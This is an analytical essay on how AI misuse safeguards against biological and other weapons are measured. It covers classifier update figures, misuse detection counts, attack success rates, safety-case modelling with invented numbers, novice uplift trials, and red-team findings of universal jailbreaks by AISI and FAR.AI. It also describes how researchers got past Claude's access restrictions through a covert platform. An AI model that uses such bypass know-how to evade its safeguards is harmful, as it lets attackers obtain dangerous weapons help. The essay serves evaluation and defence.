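Even under a sensible definition, a claim of "no universal jailbreak" does not rule out narrower ones. An attacker with ten questions could use ten narrow jailbreaks, each unlocking one answer. That would take more work than finding one technique for everything and give the safeguards more chances to catch the attacker, but the attacker would end up with the same information.

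### What an 85% improvement leaves out

Companies often describe an update by comparing it with the previous version, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to a weaker model. The main text of the announcement gives no miss rate for either the old or the new classifier. The number of fallbacks is a weak guide to the number of misses because harmful requests are presumably a tiny fraction of all biology questions. The invented numbers below show how the same 85% reduction could accompany very different results.

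| | At launch | Update that misses nothing | Update that misses most harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology requests sent to the weaker model | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful requests among them | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful requests that Fable 5 answers | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Fallbacks drop from 2,000 to 300, or 85%, in both versions of the update. One version loses no protection, but in the other, the stronger model now answers three-quarters of the harmful requests. A reader who has only the 85% figure cannot tell which version occurred.

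If the new classifier still catches everything it should, then at least 85% of the old fallbacks must have interrupted requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The figure is therefore decent evidence that the old classifier was very broad, as Anthropic meant it to be, but it isn't evidence that the new one is accurate.

Anthropic's explanation of the change has two parts. Anthropic describes biology requests as lying on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with the classifier's boundary somewhere along it. At launch, the boundary sat far toward the benign end, so the classifier also blocked a wide safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. The update moved the boundary toward the harmful end. Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

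A company that only moves the boundary to block fewer requests will reduce false positives, but it will probably also let more harmful requests through, because some of them look innocent and were blocked only because of the old margin. Making the classifier more accurate can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. If the company does both, the number that get through may rise or fall depending on the size of each change, and only a miss rate would show which happened.

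The safety margin matters because, as Anthropic warns, sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic has kept some protection against this by still sending virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, even when the user appears to be a professional biologist. It is uncertain whether the new classifier catches harmful requests that resemble the health and education questions Fable 5 now answers. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, but that is hard to turn into a number.

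The update may still have been justified, because false positives also do harm. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were studying a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Anthropic may well have measured the miss rate, found it acceptable and left it out of an announcement for customers, who mostly wanted to know whether they would see fewer interruptions. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and referred readers to the system card and risk report for the evaluation. To judge the August change, a reader would need results from the same evaluation for both the old and new classifiers.

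A company can also reduce false positives by allowing uses it previously forbade. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities with it. Some of the improvement therefore came from the new rule and some from a better classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

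Relative figures would be ambiguous even if companies applied them to misses. A developer that halved its miss rate might have gone from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. In the first case, the system would still answer one harmful request in ten, which few people would call safe.

### Why detections don't reveal misses

Companies also publish counts of misuse they have caught. These counts come from real users rather than test prompts, but they omit any misuse the company did not notice.

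Suppose a company detects 300 people who asked for help with weapons. If its monitoring catches nine out of ten such people, it missed about 33, and if it catches one in ten, it missed 2,700. The published count is 300 either way. A rising count could likewise mean that either misuse or detection has increased.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real, and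 that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests.

ChatGPT answered these requests, so its real-time safeguards had let them through, and someone found the conversations later. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. This is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards of 2025 had gaps. The figure of "hundreds" doesn't show how large the gaps were, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar requests ChatGPT refused, or how many it answered without anyone noticing.

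Even the count is difficult to interpret. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have arrived since then. A few hundred requests in three months would be a much higher rate than a few hundred in a year. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. A poison that can kill one person isn't a mass-casualty weapon, so readers can't tell how many of the conversations a weapons safeguard should have stopped. Pearl notes that the Journal didn't fully explain how the requests were detected, although it strongly implied that they came from ordinary use. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary, says it was unclear whether the people asking chatbots for such instructions wanted a weapon or were testing the systems.

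Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is much more detailed. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could also support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The report presents the cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse.

The first case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a service that doesn't retain customers' data,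 which hid the content of their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Despite the initial block, Claude later helped edit material from the same research.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic argues that its classifiers had kept the researcher from using its stronger models, and it estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

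The classifier blocked little in the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, and the classifier didn't block it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and their research concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

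Anthropic concludes from the first two cases that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they cover. The cases are consistent with that, and the bird flu researcher's reliance on weak models is good evidence that the safeguards made a difference to at least one person. But two successes don't show that the classifiers are robust, because Anthropic could only include cases it had found. In the chikungunya case, the investigation started because the classifier had worked. If the classifier had missed the request, Anthropic might never have looked at the account, and the case might not have appeared in the report.

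The same problem affects one of the report's most encouraging statements, that only one of the misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept people away, but the statement would read the same if some users misused them without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It says that most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described them as about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity", which sounds much worse. The search also covered only users whom Anthropic could connect to such institutions, so the 35 wouldn't include a lone individual with a private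 email address.

People who describe the five cases can also claim more than Anthropic does. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication. Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may have good grounds for this, but Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

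Larger counts can be even less informative about weapons. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers violations of any of its policies, including the rules on where people may use Claude, so readers cannot tell from the total how many bans were related to weapons.

To estimate how many harmful conversations its monitoring misses, a company would have to check conversations that were not flagged, for example by having reviewers read a random sample. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the harmful share at 0.1%. On a service with 100 million unflagged conversations a month, there could still be 100,000 harmful ones. Random samples are a poor way to find very rare events, which helps explain why companies test their monitoring with prompts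 they already know to be harmful. Those tests give a miss rate only for the kinds of harmful requests that someone at the company thought of.

### Can anyone compare attack success rates?

Comparing one company's figure with another's may not show whose safeguards work better. Researchers often compare attack success rates, the share of attempts in a test that obtain the harmful help sought. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Microsoft Research, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support the conclusions people draw from these comparisons about which system is safer or which attack works better. Using ideas from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences, they find that many comparisons are between unlike things or rely on measurements with low validity, meaning that they don't accurately measure what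 they are supposed to.

A chatbot's attack success rate depends on how many times testers ask each question. One tester asks Sieve 100 forbidden questions, once each, and gets one answer, a rate of 1%. Another asks Sieve the same questions up to 100 times each, counts a success if any try works, and gets answers to 63 of them, a rate of 63%. If the two testers had examined different chatbots, readers would naturally have concluded that one was far safer.

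Grading methods can create a similar gap. A tester who counts every reply that isn't a refusal will report more successes than one who asks a biologist whether the reply would actually help. The stricter count is closer to what matters for weapons, but it costs more and depends on the biologist's judgment. A question set with many borderline topics will also produce more "successes" against a system whose developer considers those topics acceptable.

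One answer is to hold as much as possible constant, as *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) does. This draft benchmark for MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI, measures how often a system responds safely to a set of hazardous prompts, including some about weapons. It then applies widely known jailbreaks to the prompts and measures again with the same automated evaluator. The drop in the score is called the resilience gap. Since the underlying prompts and the evaluator stay the same, the change should mostly reflect the attack.

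The gap alone can mislead. A system that drops from 99% safe responses to 90% under attack has a nine-point gap, while one that drops from 60% to 55% has only a five-point gap even though it is much less safe under attack. The benchmark avoids this problem by reporting grades with and without attack alongside the gap.

It also builds on a safety benchmark that covers only single exchanges in English, so it doesn't fully capture an attacker who works through a long conversation. Public jailbreaks are the ones that developers have had the most time to fix. The draft release covered only unnamed models with openly available weights, and Goel and colleagues describe the safety scores as indicators rather than guarantees. A good score would be evidence that a system resists familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a skilled person looking for a new one.

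Another approach is to measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, rather than count successes. A tester could record how many hours it took to get useful help, how much expertise and computing power this required, and how many accounts the developer closed in the process. Sieve and Fence have the same block rate but would differ greatly on this measure. A newcomer would need about 2,000 requests and 40 accounts to get 20 answers from Sieve. Getting 20 answers from Fence would take however long it took to find the one technique, and then 20 easy requests. Some outside testers already report results in this form, including cost figures from FAR.AI and a 40-fold increase in the effort required from the UK's AI Security Institute.

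The effort needed to break a safeguard is also easier to connect to a real threat. A safeguard that takes an expert team three months to break would stop nearly all novices, even though it isn't perfect. According to Digital Trends, Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's work on AI threats, believes that someone who keeps trying for long enough can get past any model's defenses. If she is right, every company's safeguards can be broken, but the persistence required differs from company to company.

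The effort needed to bypass a safeguard still needs careful reporting because it varies with the tester's skill, so a figure from a world-class team can't be applied directly to a student. It can also fall sharply after the first success. If a team needs 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next person may need ten minutes. A useful report would therefore give the effort of discovering a technique separately from the effort of reusing it, and say how quickly the developer can make it stop working. The effect of account bans needs similar reporting. As one rough measurement, in Anthropic's chikungunya case, banning every account the company had linked to the platform delayed the operator by a few days.

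## What would an independent test have to show?

An outside team could attack a company's safeguards for a month, report every result accurately and still leave readers unsure whether the safeguards are good enough, because that depends on what the company needed them to achieve. The UK's AISI published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025 after talking to developers. It is probably the closest thing to an agreed procedure, but it consists of recommendations and doesn't cover the theft of a model.

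### AISI's five steps

AISI asks the developer to begin by writing down what its safeguards have to do. For example, AISI suggests turning a usage policy that forbids users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop someone who has access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a team that patches jailbreaks, keep the other two working over time.

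In the third step, the developer collects evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer also plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement. AISI sees value in showing this reasoning to outside critics and in publishing it, with redactions where needed.

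An independent test supplies evidence for the third step, but readers need the first step to interpret it. Suppose a team of experts gets full answers to a set of forbidden questions after 40 hours. The safeguards may still have worked if they were meant to stop novices with a free weekend, but they failed if they were meant to stop a well-funded group. If the company never wrote its requirement down, it can choose whichever requirement makes the result look better.

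The five steps don't specify how many hours of resistance would be enough. AISI addressed that question in May 2025 with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

### From testers' hours to a risk limit

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument, which would claim that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a limit, *T*, that it sets before testing.

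Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one path to a weapon. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant while the developer records how long they take. Each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

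The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Experts estimate how many attempts happen each year, how long people persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. They make that last estimate for someone with no AI assistant and again for someone whose assistant has no safeguards. The expected harm per year is then

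*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the harm from one success, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*. The integral is just the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The assistant's uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant, and the developer compares this difference with *T*. (In print, the equation for *R* with no assistant contains the success curve for the unsafeguarded one. This must be a slip, because no safeguarded assistant could then show positive uplift.)

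Under this model, safeguards delay an attacker. If an attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading them. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people give up first. So the safeguards don't need to be unbreakable, as long as the delay makes enough attackers give up.

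### One pass with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, and none is an estimate of real risk.

Twenty people a year attempt to make a weapon. Fifteen give up after two months and five after ten months, which adds up to 80 months of work. A success would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, each month of work adds 1 in 10,000 to a person's chance of success, or one expected death, so the yearly total is 80 expected deaths. An assistant without safeguards makes each month five times as productive and raises the total to 400. The developer will accept at most 50 additional expected deaths a year.

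Its red team finds that getting each useful answer past the safeguards takes six hours. An attacker needs four answers for every eight-hour day of progress, so each day of progress takes another 24 hours, or three working days. Progress therefore takes four times as long. The 80 months of work yield only 20 months of progress, and 20 × 5 gives 100 expected deaths. That is 20 more than with no assistant, so the safeguards pass.

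The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Additional expected deaths per year | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Yes |
| Twice as many attempts | 40 | Yes |
| Twice as many deaths per success | 40 | Yes |
| Attackers persist twice as long | 40 | Yes |
| Each answer takes three hours of evasion, not six | 80 | No |
| The unsafeguarded assistant is twice as helpful | 120 | No |
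| Finding a jailbreak takes a month, and every answer is then free | 220 | No |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 320 | No |

Above all, a test has to show whether attackers must spend time getting past the safeguards for every answer, as with the imaginary chatbot Sieve, or only once, as with Fence. If they need only one search and it takes a month, or 160 working hours, an attacker with ten months can use the assistant at full strength for the other nine. A company could still announce that its safeguards held out for a month, which would sound more impressive than six hours per answer. The testers' curves show whether the delay repeats with each answer, which a single number of hours would hide.

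Different starting numbers could change the order of the rows. For instance, if the developer had started just under its limit, doubling the number of attempts would also have made it fail.

A published jailbreak wouldn't cause all this harm at once, because each attempt takes weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the yearly rate of harm took about three months to exceed the limit. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness within one month, or to restrict access if it can't, so it would have acted in time. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary, and a month would be far too slow if someone could make a weapon in a few days with a jailbroken assistant. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

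### Eight requirements for a useful test

The list below combines requirements taken directly from the work of AISI and of Clymer and colleagues with others that follow from the ways a test result can mislead.

1. **Test the system that people use, or a weaker one.** Otherwise, a company could earn a good result for a setup that no attacker faces. Clymer and colleagues allow the tested version to differ from the real one only if the differences don't make it harder to break. OpenAI's tests of Astra without its classifiers fit this rule, although they give only a minimum for the full system. The rule matters most when a company sells one model through several services. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case used a service that keeps no customer data, so a test of monitoring on the ordinary Claude app wouldn't have applied to it.

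2. **Name the attacker's skill, time and budget, and give testers at least as much of each.** Without this, readers may take a short test by generalists as protection against a patient specialist. Clymer and colleagues would give testers whatever a real novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets, and at least as much information about the safeguards. They would also pay testers for breaking the system, drop those who perform much worse than their colleagues, and exclude anyone with shares in the company.

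3. **Define success before the test, and have specialists grade the answers.** A company that defines success afterward can always find a definition that its safeguards meet. Graders without the right training may count fluent nonsense as a dangerous answer or overlook a correct one. The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the test questions in advance, since they could tune the system to those questions alone. Partial successes also need a score. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets the same responses as unrestricted access, so a technique that recovers most of their value wouldn't count as one. It would still show up on their curves.

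4. **Report each type of weapon separately.** A system that misses half of the 50 biology requests in a test of 1,000, and nothing else, still has an overall block rate of 97.5%. Clymer and colleagues also want the questions to cover every stage of the path to a weapon, in the proportions that an attacker would need. A system might do well on the early stages and badly on the later ones.

5. **Test monitoring and bans as well as blocking.** A test of blocking alone can be too harsh on a company that quickly catches people who keep trying, and it can't reveal bans that are easy to get around. Clymer and colleagues handle this with two teams. The first keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost them, and the developer adds time to its score for each ban. The second measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that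 testers can't try. This time can matter enormously. A newcomer to Sieve needed about 40 accounts to get 20 answers. If replacing an account takes ten minutes, the bans cost less than seven hours in total, and if it takes two days, they cost 80 days.

6. **Test a version without safeguards too.** Otherwise, safeguards can get the credit for a model's ignorance, the problem that Bowen and colleagues' chemistry experiment exposed. Only the developer can provide this version of a closed model, so testers can't meet this requirement without its cooperation.

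7. **Repeat the tests after each change.** Otherwise a company can keep citing results for a system it has replaced. A full test every time isn't realistic, since the hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. Testers could rerun known jailbreaks and a fixed set of prompts after a small patch, and begin a new open-ended search after a new model or a rewritten classifier policy. Clymer and colleagues prefer testing that never stops, for example through a bug bounty, because many more people start looking for weaknesses once a model is public.

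8. **Let testers publish bad results.** Suppose a company hires four teams and each has a 50% chance of finding a serious jailbreak. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. A company that can choose which report to release will therefore nearly always have a clean one. Testers can wait for a fix before they publish, and they can leave out how the jailbreak works.

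### Does blocking an answer prevent harm?

Safeguards could do well in such a test and still prevent little harm if the answers they blocked wouldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. The best public evidence on this comes from a laboratory experiment with novices.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of two funders that advised on the design but had no authority over it.

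The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a harmless type. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap of one person.

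Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

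Records of participants' activity suggest why the models didn't help more. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube, which a chatbot's safeguards don't restrict, as their most useful resource, above any single model.

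So in mid-2025, blocking a novice's questions probably prevented less harm than the models' high scores on biology tests implied. For work done entirely on a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The two studies are compatible, since a chatbot can tell someone what to do without giving them the skill to do it. A blocked answer may therefore matter more while an attacker is planning than during lab work.

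The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result may suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. They calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks or so, and today's models are more capable still. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

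One of the trial's authors adds two cautions in an article for METR (2026). The trial tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, not whether it helps a team of experts design something new. It may also have understated what the models could do, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem with an experiment. The author still thinks the trial showed a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

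The uncertainty is large enough to change a decision. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The invented example used a multiplier of five. With a multiplier of 1.32, there would be about 26 additional expected deaths a year without any safeguards, which is within the limit of 50. With 2.35, there would be 108, more than twice the limit.

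The trial also had no group that used the models with all their safeguards on, so it measured how much help was available but not how much of it the safeguards would have removed. A trial with three groups (internet only, safeguarded AI and unsafeguarded AI) could measure both, but it would have to be much bigger. By the standard formula, it would need roughly 430 people per group, or about 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

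Even the smaller trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's article, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. That seems more realistic than a trial for every release. The author adds that this schedule makes sense only where a company can tighten the safeguards afterward, which isn't possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

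### The guesses behind the attacker model

Critics can object that the safety case combines a careful measurement with many guesses. Testers can measure how long it takes to get past a classifier, but nobody has measured how many people a year would try to make a biological weapon, or how many months they would persist. The outline by Clymer and colleagues gives only "expert assessment" as evidence for several claims, including that the test questions are representative and that the inputs to the attacker model are cautious. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise threat models and for tests with clear controls.

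Experts predicted the result of the novice trial poorly. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 16%, and virologists gave 40%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison is rough, but a developer would naturally ask virologists for this kind of estimate. Their error would have made the developer more cautious, but an expert could just as easily be wrong about a different input in a way that makes the developer less cautious.

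Estimates of the overall danger vary even more. The same forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3% that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert also put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. The matching medians could give a false impression of agreement. Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after respondents had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts, and the range narrowed considerably. Respondents may have learned something, or they may only have moved toward the group.

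Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the formula's assumptions are also false. For example, the formula treats attempts as independent, but attackers can share a jailbreak. It also assumes that AI affects an attacker only by changing how long the work takes, although a helpful assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have started.

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They recommend making each guess cautious, so that errors tend to overstate the risk. They also warn that an overly cautious model would repeatedly raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several possible paths.

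The reply is mostly convincing. A company that releases a dangerous model behind safeguards has already guessed that few enough people will get past them, and using the formula means writing that guess down. But a result like "20 expected deaths, limit 50" looks far more solid than it is. Companies could make such results less misleading by publishing the testers' curves separately from the attacker model, so that critics could put in their own numbers. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online, which makes this fairly easy.

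Some results can be interpreted without most of the guesses. In the invented example, an unsafeguarded assistant makes each month of work five times as productive. Safeguards that make progress at least five times slower would cancel that advantage, no matter how many people try, how long they persist or how many a success would kill. Clymer and colleagues similarly say that experts may not need the formula if jailbreaking clearly takes more time than the answers save. The main unknown is then how much the unsafeguarded model speeds up the work, which further trials could measure.

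This shortcut works only if attackers have to spend time getting past the safeguards for every answer. If they need one month to find a jailbreak that works every time after that, anyone in the example willing to spend more than five working weeks would still do better with the assistant than without it.

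## What have outside testers found?

Outside testers have mostly searched for jailbreaks that an attacker can find once and reuse. By the end of 2025, British government testers had found one in every system they tried. In July 2026, a nonprofit found hundreds in two well-known models and none in two others. Other testers have published success rates as high as 88%, or transcripts in which chatbots discuss biological attacks. The testers had different access, asked different questions and counted different things as success, which may explain why their results look contradictory.

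### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. Its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a company's policies forbid. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were roughly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

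AISI also measured progress by comparing two leading models released six months apart. On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of harmful biology requests. On the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new technique, which got the model to comply with 89% of such requests. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The true difference may be slightly larger, because reaching 98% on the newer model might have taken longer.

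A seven-hour search would hardly delay the attacker in the invented example, who works for ten months. But that attacker is a novice, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. AISI doesn't estimate how much longer, although a safety case would need that number.

The time AISI's experts needed to find jailbreaks also varied widely between models and types of request. They found a biology jailbreak for one company's recent model in 30 minutes, but needed about ten times as long for another company's. On one model, they needed five hours for biology but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. They jailbroke an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in 20 minutes. Some systems answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and requests are tested. The 40-fold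 increase comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended subjects, so it isn't an industry average.

Companies also can't count on smarter models being safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition, which covered many kinds of malicious request. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

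The report calls the two models "A" and "B" and doesn't name their developers. Its chapter on safeguards also omits how many systems "every" refers to, how many requests each test used and how many experts took part. AISI says that it wants to show trends rather than rank developers, and that it withholds details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but not the companies' names. AISI may also be withholding the names because it relies on companies for access, and they might give less of it to a tester that embarrassed them. A government has therefore published an aggregate description too, and readers can't tell whether the chatbot they use is the 10-minute model or the seven-hour one.

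### Access that ordinary attackers lack

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), see much more of a company's safeguards than the public does. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave them versions of Claude ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, prototypes of its classifiers, documents on the classifiers' design and known weaknesses, and detailed rules on what the classifiers should block. They could also see the classifiers' scores directly.

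With this help, the government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One of them led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that technique. The testers also built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. They found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released its models, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any universal jailbreak worked on a version customers were already using.

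This kind of access makes a test demanding, because a tester who can see the classifier's score knows at once whether a change has helped. It also makes it hard to judge the real threat from the results, since an outsider without that access might have needed months to find the same jailbreaks, or might never have found them. Anthropic doesn't report the hours spent, the success rates or the number of jailbreaks, so readers can't tell whether its classifiers became harder to break as the work continued. Its admission that universal jailbreaks existed is easy to believe, though, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own safeguards.

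AISI has also worked with OpenAI. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies mentions ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as examples. The talk's summary gives a 100% success rate across frontier models, which presumably means the team broke every model, not that every attempt worked. Davies calls a jailbreak universal if it gets a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. He reports that dedicated engineering has made the attacks much harder.

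### 1,500 attacks on four models

For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the companies' interfaces for software developers. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations that seemed likely to work.

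Timm and colleagues tested the attacks using 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the rest were less technical but openly harmful. Testing every combination on all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If an attack worked on at least four of the eight, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one subject.

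| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

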